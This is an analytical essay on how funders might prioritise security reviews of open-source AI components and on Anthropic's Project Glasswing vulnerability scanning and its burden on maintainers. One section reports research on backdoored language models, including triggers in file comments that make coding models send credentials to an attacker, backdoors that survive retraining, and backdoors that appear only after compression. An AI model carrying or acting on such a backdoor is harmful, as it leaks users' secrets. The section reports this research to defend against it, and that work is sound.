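A review of LiteLLM's code in February could not have found malicious code that attackers added in March. According to Integrity360, the attackers targeted the credentials that LiteLLM's chief executive used to publish releases. A reviewer could have asked who held such credentials and whether a second person had to approve each release. Answering those questions takes a few hours, and the answers matter to the users of every tool that depends on the library. The Atlantic Council describes two other recent attacks, Shai-Hulud and Miasma, on maintainers' accounts and the systems for releasing code. A review of a shared library should therefore cover both its code and how its maintainers publish it.

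### Model families

Developers often make new open-weight models by modifying existing ones, which creates families of related models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped these links among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One IBM model, Granite 3.1, had 146 derivatives over five generations. Some families were nearly 40 generations deep.

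Granite's tree also shows that a backdoor in a derivative could spread widely even if IBM's original were sound. The original had 18 direct children, of which 13 were compressed copies and 5 were retrained models. The other 128 derivatives all descended from two of the retrained models.

The study counts only links that uploaders declare, so some families are probably larger than they appear. A derivative's description is also about half as long as its parent's on average, which can make it harder for users to learn what they are running.

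The earlier finding that 52 base models accounted for 80% of retrained versions suggests that a few reviews could protect many derivatives, but the leading model families change quickly. Lambert and Brand found that Mistral's models accounted for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and later fell to 11%, while Qwen's reached 69% by February 2026. Although these shares are for whole organisations, each with many base models, they suggest that a funder should seek early access to the next Qwen model rather than review whichever old model has the most derivatives.

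Applications built on models are also concentrated on a small share of them. Hugging Face hosts small web applications called Spaces. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) reports that only 57,414 of about 2.56 million models were linked to any Space, and that the top tenth of those linked models had 79.8% of the links.

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced several kinds of use for 16,977 models that Protect AI's database had flagged. They found references to 3,757 of these models in 5,040 GitHub repositories. One small sentiment classifier, lxyuan/distilbert-student, appeared in 449 repositories and 82 Spaces and had 24 retrained derivatives. A ranking based on any one of these counts would understate its reach.

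A flag from Protect AI doesn't show that a model is malicious. The flagged model with the most references was a test model that developers mainly use in automated checks. Only 43 of the 419 derivatives of flagged models had flags of their own, but that may understate the problem, because Protect AI had not scanned most of distilbert-student's derivatives.

### What a derivative inherits

Of distilbert-student's 24 derivatives, only four had moved to the safer safetensors format, and the other 20 kept a format that can run code. Retraining normally writes a new file, so the derivatives don't necessarily contain whatever was in the parent's file. Malicious code in that file would mainly threaten people who load the parent, including anyone who retrains it.

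A backdoor in a model's weights can pass directly to models derived from it. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in each of three Qwen coding models. When the models read a certain comment in a file, they sent a project's credentials to an attacker. The researchers then retrained the models, first on harmless examples and then by rewarding them for completing programming tasks. The table shows how often the trigger worked, including in versions the researchers had altered to make the backdoor last.

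| Model size | Backdoor | Before retraining | After harmless examples | After rewarded tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | Ordinary | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | Ordinary | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | Ordinary | 100% | 7% | 8% |
| 3 billion | Made to last | – | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | Made to last | – | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | Made to last | – | 37% | 36% |

Each rate comes from 100 trials, so a difference of one or two points isn't meaningful. The large fall from 100% to 20% doesn't make the derivative safe. If an attacker placed the trigger in five files and each attempt were independent, a 20% success rate would give a 67% chance that at least one worked.

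Other experiments also found that backdoors weaken but often survive retraining. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) reported that ordinary backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effect over several rounds of retraining, while one that the researchers designed to last kept over 99%. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor that leaked a developer's hidden instructions still worked about 40% of the time after retraining on news articles. The retrained model classified 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a clean model, so its owner would have had no reason to suspect it.

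Zhan and colleagues did not test compression or merging, which combines the weights of several models. Compression is meant to save memory while keeping a model's behaviour, so it probably preserves most backdoors. Merging might weaken a backdoor that the other models lack. An attacker could also, in principle, build a backdoor that appears only after compression, because compression rounds the weights predictably. A review of a base model should therefore include its most popular compressed versions.

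### Adding reach by component

Suppose five AI tools each have a reach of 10 and share one component, and a sixth tool has a reach of 30 and shares no components with them. The component and the sixth tool's own code each have one serious flaw. A review always finds the flaw, and the funder can pay for two reviews.

| | Ranking by project | Ranking by component |
|---|---|---|
| First review | Sixth tool: 30 | Shared component: 50 |
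| Second review | One of the five tools: 10 | Sixth tool: 30 |
| Reach protected | 40 | 80 |

The sixth tool comes first in the ranking by project because no other tool has a reach above 10. The component has a reach of 50, but it may not appear in a ranking of AI tools.

The figure of 40 assumes that the second reviewer gets the flaw fixed only in the tool under review. If the reviewer traces the flaw to the component and its maintainers fix it for everyone, that ranking also protects 80. Paying a reviewer for the few extra hours it takes to trace a flaw to its source could therefore be one of the best uses of the budget.

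The advantage of reviewing the component also depends on how many tools adopt the fix. If only three of the five do, reviewing the component protects 30, the same as reviewing the sixth tool. In the ShadowMQ case, four of the six projects had dealt with the flaw by November 2025, if vLLM's change of engine counts. At that rate, reviewing the component would protect about 33, so the funder would have good reason to spend some of the money on getting fixes adopted.

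Adding together the reach of the five tools can also overstate the harm from a flaw in their shared component. If the same companies run all five, that flaw may do little more harm than a flaw in one tool. The funder should add up the separate harm the flaw would cause through each tool, instead of counting the same users five times.

Counting findings exaggerates a programme's success much more. ShadowMQ led to separate CVE records for Llama Stack, vLLM, TensorRT-LLM and Max Server, so a programme judged on CVEs could claim four successes for one mistake. Each fix protected different users, but after the first discovery, a full review of another server was more work than necessary to find the same flaw. A programme could count the mistake once, then record how many users each fix protected.

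### Choosing reviews one at a time

Choosing the best set of reviews across hundreds of projects and components is a coverage problem. Each review covers the flaws in the code it examines. Each flaw is weighted by the combined reach of the projects that contain it, and it counts only once even if several reviews cover it.

Checking every possible set of projects is usually impractical, since there are over 17 trillion ways to choose 10 projects from 100. The greedy method is much quicker. The funder picks the review that adds the most protection, recalculates what each remaining review would add, and repeats until the money runs out. In the example, the funder would pick the component first, then the sixth tool.

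The greedy method doesn't always find the best set. Suppose three projects contain copied code with six flaws, a to f, each worth 10. Project P contains a, b and c, project Q contains d, e and f, and project R contains b, c, e and f. If only two projects can be reviewed, the greedy method picks R first, because its flaws are worth 40. Either of the others then adds only 10, for a total of 50. Reviewing P and Q would have covered all six flaws, for a total of 60.

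The greedy method can't do much worse than this, however. Let B be the value of the best possible set of k reviews, and let Gᵢ be the value of the first i greedy choices. Adding the whole best set to those choices would raise the value to at least B. At least one of its k reviews must therefore add (B − Gᵢ)/k or more, and the greedy choice adds at least as much as that. The shortfall then shrinks at every step:

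B − Gᵢ₊₁ ≤ (1 − 1/k) × (B − Gᵢ)

After k reviews, the shortfall is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of B. With two reviews, that limit is 25%, so the greedy method achieves at least 75% of the best result. With ten reviews, it achieves at least 65%. As k grows, the maximum shortfall approaches 1/e, or about 37%, so the guarantee never falls below about 63%.

The argument allows for imperfect reviews. Suppose each review in the worked example has an independent 50% chance of finding the flaw. The first review of the component is then worth 25, a review of the sixth tool is worth 15, and a second review of the component is worth 12.5. That second review would come before a first review of an unrelated tool with a reach of 20, which is worth 10. The 12.5 is probably too high, though, because similar reviewers tend to miss the same flaws.

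The guarantee requires that an extra review never reduce the total protection, and that it add no more after other reviews than it would have added before them. The second condition can fail when a server has two flaws, either of which gives an attacker full control. Fixing one may protect nobody until someone fixes the other, so each review looks worthless alone and the greedy method might choose neither. In the vLLM video attack, by contrast, the attacker needed both flaws, so fixing either one would have stopped the attack.

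The reviews must also take the same amount of time. If they don't, the funder can rank them by protection per hour, but the resulting plan can be far from the best. With a budget of 100 hours, a one-hour review worth 2 would rank above a 100-hour review worth 100, and choosing the short one would leave too few hours for the other. A simple remedy is to compare the greedy plan with the single most valuable review that fits the budget and choose the better of the two. That guarantees about 32% of the best result, half the earlier guarantee.

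The greedy method's guarantee applies to the value the funder calculates. If nobody has recorded that SGLang copied vLLM's code, the method can't account for it. Of Ada Logics' 25 AI projects, the 20 with vulnerable dependencies would be a good place to start a map of shared components, but someone would have to search for copied code separately.

### Safe components in unsafe use

A component that is safe on its own can be unsafe in a particular tool. Oligo's researchers consider Pickle fine "in a tightly controlled environment". A reviewer who examined only ZeroMQ's Python library might have concluded that recv_pyobj() worked as intended, because the danger came from servers that used it on messages from untrusted senders.

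The danger also varied between servers. According to NVD, vLLM's flaw affected only installations that used the old engine to spread a model across several machines, and an attacker first had to take over the main machine or redirect its network traffic. One of the SGLang flaws that CERT/CC published in May affected a part of the server that accepted connections from any network by default once a user had switched on multimodal mode. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, some clearly on inference servers in commercial use.

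Developers can be equally careless with models. Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,156 Python files that used flagged models and found no recurring pattern of developers checking where a model came from. Some developers had switched on trust_remote_code, a setting that lets a downloaded model's own code run on their machine, and a review of the model's weights would not detect that mistake.

After reviewing a shared component, a funder should therefore pay for a short check of how each major tool uses it. Suppose the component review takes 50 hours and each check takes four. If both are equally likely to find a serious flaw, the component review protects 1 unit of reach per hour and a check protects 2.5. If unsafe use is a fifth as likely as a flaw in the component, a check protects 0.5 units per hour and should come after the component review. It should also come after the review of the sixth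 tool if that review takes 50 hours.

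## Records of mass scanning by AI: the cost of checking and fixing

The earlier plans divided reviewers' hours as if finding flaws were the main cost of making software safer. This assumption is reasonable for human audits, which cost the Sovereign Tech Agency $9,440 per fixed issue. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws with its strongest AI models, has tested the assumption on a far larger scale.

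### Glasswing's first results

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could fix important software before comparable models spread. It invited about 150 more in June. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

The launch funding for Anthropic's Project Glasswing mostly paid for running its model, Mythos. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Project Glasswing to Use AI to Fix Software Bugs With AI*. In tests before the launch, Mythos found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

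Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. By 22 May, Mythos had reported 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were high or critical.

The resulting rates, 90.6% and 62.4%, are shares of the 1,752 checked findings. They don't cover the 16,817 findings that Mythos rated medium or low. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings rated higher and predicted nearly 3,900 serious flaws. That prediction is right only if the checked findings were typical of the rest.

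By the same date, Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 high or critical flaws, and the maintainers had patched 75 of them (14%). The 530 apparently include 175 that only the model had rated and that went straight to maintainers who had asked for unchecked reports, so the 530 are not simply a subset of the 1,094. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many flaws were still early in their 90-day disclosure window. Some maintainers had probably shipped fixes without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic had not counted those fixes. The reports were also adding work for maintainers who were already overloaded, and some of them had asked Anthropic to slow down.

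### The figures in November

Anthropic's later figures help separate these reasons. The table covers flaws of all severities, so its May column can't be compared with the 75 patches for 530 serious flaws. The November column also includes findings by other Claude models. The figures come from Anthropic, except May's count of confirmed findings, which comes from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*.

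| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The disclosure window no longer explained most of the gap by November, more than 160 days after the May update. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those 1,596 flaws would still have been unpatched.

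Uncounted patches don't explain the low share of fixes either. If Anthropic had missed as many patches as it counted, maintainers would still have fixed only a quarter of the reported flaws. The true number of patches could also be lower than 629. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger, Anthropic's public list of individual findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) compares the 217 with all 37,966 suspected flaws. This makes maintainers look slower than they are, because they can't fix flaws nobody has reported to them.

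Maintainers' workload is therefore probably an important reason that reports go unpatched, but some of the reports may not deserve a patch. Of the 5,087 reported findings, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside check. For the 6,376 findings that outside firms checked, Anthropic gives a true-positive rate of 94.2%. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), that rate counts duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix as true positives.

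Three of Anthropic's totals fell between October and November because the company discovered many duplicates among its reported findings. Garrity counted 1,654 duplicates in the ledger's 7,349 entries, or 23%. Repeating a scan may cost little, but someone has to work out which results are new.

Claude's severity ratings were also too high by maintainers' standards. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among findings both Claude and maintainers had rated by late August, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers usually record a rating when they publish an advisory, so they may not have rated the least important findings. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has an interest in showing that raw counts mislead, but the ratings come from Anthropic's ledger.

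The backlog is growing. Between May and November, the number of suspected flaws rose by 14,947 and the number of confirmed flaws by 4,283.

### What a $50 scan costs

Suppose an AI scan costs $50 and produces 15 findings, and an expert who charges $100 an hour needs four hours to check each one. Checking them all takes 60 hours and costs $6,000, so the scan is under 1% of the total cost. Halving the price of the scan would save $25, while removing five false findings before the expert saw them would save $2,000.

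If 10 of the 15 findings were real and each of those took 12 hours to fix, the repairs would cost another $12,000.

Four hours per check may be too low. According to CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), a single report can take hours to days to evaluate, partly because maintainers must decide whether the reported behaviour matters in their project. For example, an action that needs administrator rights is not a vulnerability in a program that only administrators can run. At two working days per finding, checking would cost $24,000.

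Finding flaws still costs more than checking them in some cases. If each check costs $400, this happens when the search costs more than $400 per finding. Momeu and Sen's audits of git2 cost about 10 cents per finding, whereas human audits usually cost thousands of dollars. Anthropic spent just under $20,000 searching OpenBSD, which is more than the checks would cost if the search produced fewer than 50 findings. A funder can therefore treat a broad AI scan as almost free, but should still budget for a deep search for subtle flaws.

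As of November, Anthropic's backlog held 31,590 suspected flaws that outside firms had not reviewed. Under the same assumptions, checking them all would take about 126,000 hours, or a year's work for 63 people, and cost roughly $12.6 million.

### When another finding adds little

The earlier model kept f, the chance that a fix arrives in time, constant. A simple example shows how far it can fall.

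Suppose a project's maintainers have 160 hours a month for security, and each report takes four hours to check and 12 to fix. They can check and fix 10 real flaws a month. If 20 reports arrive and the maintainers check them all first, they have 80 hours left and fix six or seven. If 40 arrive, they spend the whole month checking and fix nothing. They could instead fix each flaw before opening the next report, which would keep the number of fixes at 10, but a report of a critical flaw might go unread for weeks.

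Once maintainers are fixing as much as they can, a new finding helps only if it is serious enough to replace something they would otherwise have fixed. A funder should then compare the value of an hour of review with that of an hour of repair, just as the equal-value rule compares hours spent on different projects.

The earlier six-project plan for 100 hours had a value of 1.58. If the maintainers of the top project can't fix anything more, reviewing it becomes worthless, and the best alternative is to spread the 100 hours over the next eight projects, for a value of 0.96. If 50 hours of paid repair work would restore the top project's capacity, the funder could spend the other 50 on review, for a value of 1.12. Repair work would be worth buying as long as it took no more than about 61 of the 100 hours.

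A disclosure deadline can make a finding harmful. Let a be the chance that attackers exploit a flaw if its finder tells nobody, and b the chance that they exploit it if the finder publishes it unfixed. Telling nobody leaves a risk of a. Reporting the flaw with a deadline leaves a risk of (1 − f) × b, so it reduces the risk only if

f > 1 − a/b

If a is 20% and b is 60%, reporting helps only if maintainers have more than a two-in-three chance of meeting the deadline. If attackers are more likely to find the flaw themselves and a is 50%, that chance only has to be more than one in six.

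The dispute over shorter deadlines is largely about these two numbers. Supporters of shorter deadlines argue that *a* has risen. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports more rediscovery of flaws but gives no rate. In Garrity's August count, maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them, which at least confirms that others sometimes find the same flaws first. Marcus Hutchins warns that maintainers will burn out, which would lower *f*.

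So far, attackers do not seem to be exploiting many of the new flaws. VulnCheck counted 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, more than double the total for 2025, according to ITPro. But in an August episode of the podcast Open Source Security (2026), Garrity said that the number of exploited vulnerabilities was not growing from year to year. This suggests that the chance of attackers exploiting a typical flaw is still low, though they could catch up quickly once they have comparable models.

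The formula leaves out two benefits of deadlines. A deadline can make maintainers work faster, and publication lets users protect themselves, for example by switching off the affected feature. The formula also assumes that every report has a deadline, which isn't always true.

### What maintainers have experienced

Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026) reports that lead developer Daniel Stenberg permanently ended curl's payments for vulnerability reports in January 2026 because low-quality AI reports had overwhelmed the project. This removed a reason to send careless reports, but genuine findings began arriving in large numbers that spring.

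OpenSSL's team told the magazine in August that its security inbox had grown from around nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. If each took four hours, the work would rise from 36 hours a month to 280, or nearly two full-time jobs. This may be an overestimate, since enquiries probably take less time than reports. Small projects could be worse off. In March, Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reported that poor AI submissions were mostly going to the most popular projects, which have more people to deal with them, but that smaller projects feared they would be next.

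In October Anthropic began sending unchecked findings to projects that ask for them, through a free service called OSS Scanner, which leaves the checking to maintainers. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company's capacity to validate findings had become the bottleneck. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says the service suits projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

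Evidence on the quality of these reports is mixed. Security testers assessed 97 findings from an early version, all rated high or critical, across 48 projects. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was invalid, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation called Anthropic's reports, including its raw model output, "as good and sometimes better than what we get from people". He especially valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify those immediately.

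The results at curl were much less impressive. On 5 November the project received 45 suspected vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs and three weren't bugs at all. The remaining report was completely wrong, and following its advice would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

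These results don't necessarily conflict. The scanner rated 44 of curl's 45 findings as low severity, while the testers examined only findings rated high or critical. The curl project had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. It is one of the most closely examined open-source projects, so it may have had few serious flaws left to find.

At four hours per report, checking curl's 45 reports would cost $18,000, or $3,600 per confirmed vulnerability. At the rate the firms found in May, checking would cost about $640 per confirmed serious flaw. The curl team got 36 genuine bugs from the reports, but Stenberg considers many of them theoretical problems that no user had encountered. He may reconsider taking part if later findings are as trivial.

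Projects with enough people can benefit from a surge of reports. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that in October curl's developers brought a release forward by several weeks because of one significant flaw, and fixed 21 less serious vulnerabilities in the same version.

### Getting more flaws fixed

The table compares several remedies for the earlier example of a project with 160 hours and 20 reports a month. The improvements are assumptions, and every report in the example describes a real flaw.

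| Remedy | Assumed effect | Flaws fixed per month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 hours to check, 12 to fix | 6.7 |
| Slower disclosure | Only 10 reports arrive | 10 |
| Paid triage | 1 hour to check | 11.7 |
| Supplied patches | 6 hours to fix | 13.3 |
| Paid triage and supplied patches | 1 hour to check, 6 to fix | 20 |

Slower disclosure costs a funder nothing and keeps maintainers from getting more reports than they can handle. But if the search keeps finding 20 flaws a month and only 10 are reported, the backlog of unreported flaws grows by 10 a month, and attackers may find some of them. Anthropic now promises to agree on a pace with maintainers before sending many findings to one project, though it is also shortening the deadline for each flaw. Maintainers who are making progress may get 14 extra days. Reports from OSS Scanner have no deadline until Anthropic validates them.

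A slower pace works best when the most serious findings go first. That requires reliable severity ratings, and in Garrity's comparison the model's ratings were too high to order the findings well.

Supplied patches give the largest increase in flaws fixed per month in the table, but only because the figure is based on the assumption that they halve the repair time. Some of the patches that curl received were almost exactly right, but more often a person still had to analyse a very long report and write the fix. If supplied patches cut the repair time only from 12 hours to nine, the maintainers would fix 8.9 flaws a month, fewer than with paid triage.

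Companies can fix their own code much faster than open-source projects can. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanning and patching tool, one of the company's models helped patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies not having to wait for volunteers to accept a change. This suggests that getting a patch accepted is often harder than writing one.

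Repair times are also hard to predict. In a talk hosted by OWASP (2026), a software security non-profit, speakers discussed the effort behind 1,127 fixed vulnerabilities in 20 open-source projects, including Firefox and PostgreSQL. They found that severity did not indicate how much work a fix would take. Maintainers who always fix the most severe flaw first may therefore spend a month on it when they could have fixed several slightly less severe ones. Ranking flaws by harm prevented per hour of repair would be better, as it is for reviews.

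Paid triage is less risky than supplied patches because a mistaken check does not put new code into a project. Its main limit is that outsiders may not know what the maintainers consider a vulnerability. For example, a firm can reproduce a crash that the maintainers may decide doesn't matter. Triage is more useful if the maintainers first write down which inputs an attacker controls and how they rate severity, so that the paid checkers can apply those rules to hundreds of reports.

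None of these remedies helps a project that nobody maintains, like two of the 25 that Ada Logics reviewed. Someone has to take it over, or its users have to switch to something else. Chainguard has promised $50 million and 100 engineers for open-source security and wants to act as a maintainer of last resort, according to TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026).

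AI might also make it cheaper to rewrite abandoned software. Stenberg mentions a recent conversion of curl to Rust that cost a reported $8,600. But the conversion took about three weeks, and in that time curl's own developers fixed more than 200 bugs that remained unfixed in the copy. He also estimates that a memory-safe language such as Rust would have prevented only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl had confirmed in 2026. Replacing an active project this way makes little sense. A rewrite of an abandoned project wouldn't miss any new fixes, but it would still need a maintainer.

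### Alpha-Omega, Akrites and Gold Eagle

Alpha-Omega's $12.5 million fund is specifically for helping maintainers triage and repair the large number of reported flaws, according to the Atlantic Council. At $400 per check, it would pay for about 31,000 checks, which would roughly clear Anthropic's unreviewed backlog but leave nothing for repairs. Anthropic has also partnered with Alpha-Omega to help maintainers process reports.

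In August Anthropic announced another $35 million for a Defender Advantage Fund, according to TNW (2026). The fund will support patches for widely used projects, automated scanning and patching that others can copy, and designs that rule out whole classes of attack. All three contribute more directly to repair than the launch funding did. However, Anthropic is providing the money as credits, which can pay for computing but not for a maintainer's salary.

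Akrites, which the Linux Foundation announced at the end of June, is one of at least five industry coalitions and projects that appeared within about two months to speed up repairs and help maintainers keep pace with AI-generated reports. Project Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat, is the largest by announced size, with $5 billion and 20,000 engineers to identify flaws and distribute tested patches. Maintainers now have several groups to deal with, and these groups could easily duplicate one another's work unless they share what they find.

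The US government launched Gold Eagle in July to find and fix vulnerabilities faster. The White House calls the intended result "a vulnerability clearinghouse" for open-source software and companies that run critical infrastructure. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Treasury, the Department of Defense and private companies should take part.

A clearing house could combine duplicate reports like those the Linux kernel team receives every day, so that maintainers check each flaw once. If half of the 20 reports in the earlier example were duplicates, removing them would raise the number of fixes from 6.7 to 10. A project whose reports are mostly distinct would benefit little, and maintainers would still need time to make the repairs. A central store of unfixed flaws would also be valuable to an attacker who broke into it.

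### An earlier estimate of the total cost

Before Glasswing, an independent writer roughly estimated the cost of using AI to fix most vulnerabilities in open-source software. The median was $1.9 billion, with a 90% interval from about $31 million to $168 billion. A few extremely expensive scenarios raised the mean to about $140 billion.

The calculation left out the cost of human supervisors and reviewers, as its author acknowledged. Glasswing suggests that this is now the main cost of a broad scan. The author also ranked funding as the most urgent of three problems and maintainers' slow responses as the least urgent. The reverse is arguably true now, because AI companies run many scans for free and Project Lightwell's announced $5 billion is more than double the median estimate, while many maintainers can't handle the reports they already have.

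The remaining problem was hardware flaws that arise from the way processors work. Scanning open-source code does little about these, and a software fix may be impossible or may slow the machine down. The author's concern about timing also still holds. The estimate assumed that attackers would have models 6 to 9 months behind the best, close to the 6 to 12 months that Anthropic predicted in June.

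Glasswing doesn't yet show whether the $1.9 billion estimate is too high. If all 37,966 suspected flaws were real and each took four hours to check and 12 to fix, at $100 an hour, the total would be about $61 million, or 3% of the estimate. But those flaws are only the ones Anthropic's models have found so far, in only part of the world's open-source software. The work would also take about 600,000 hours, and few people know these projects well enough to do it.
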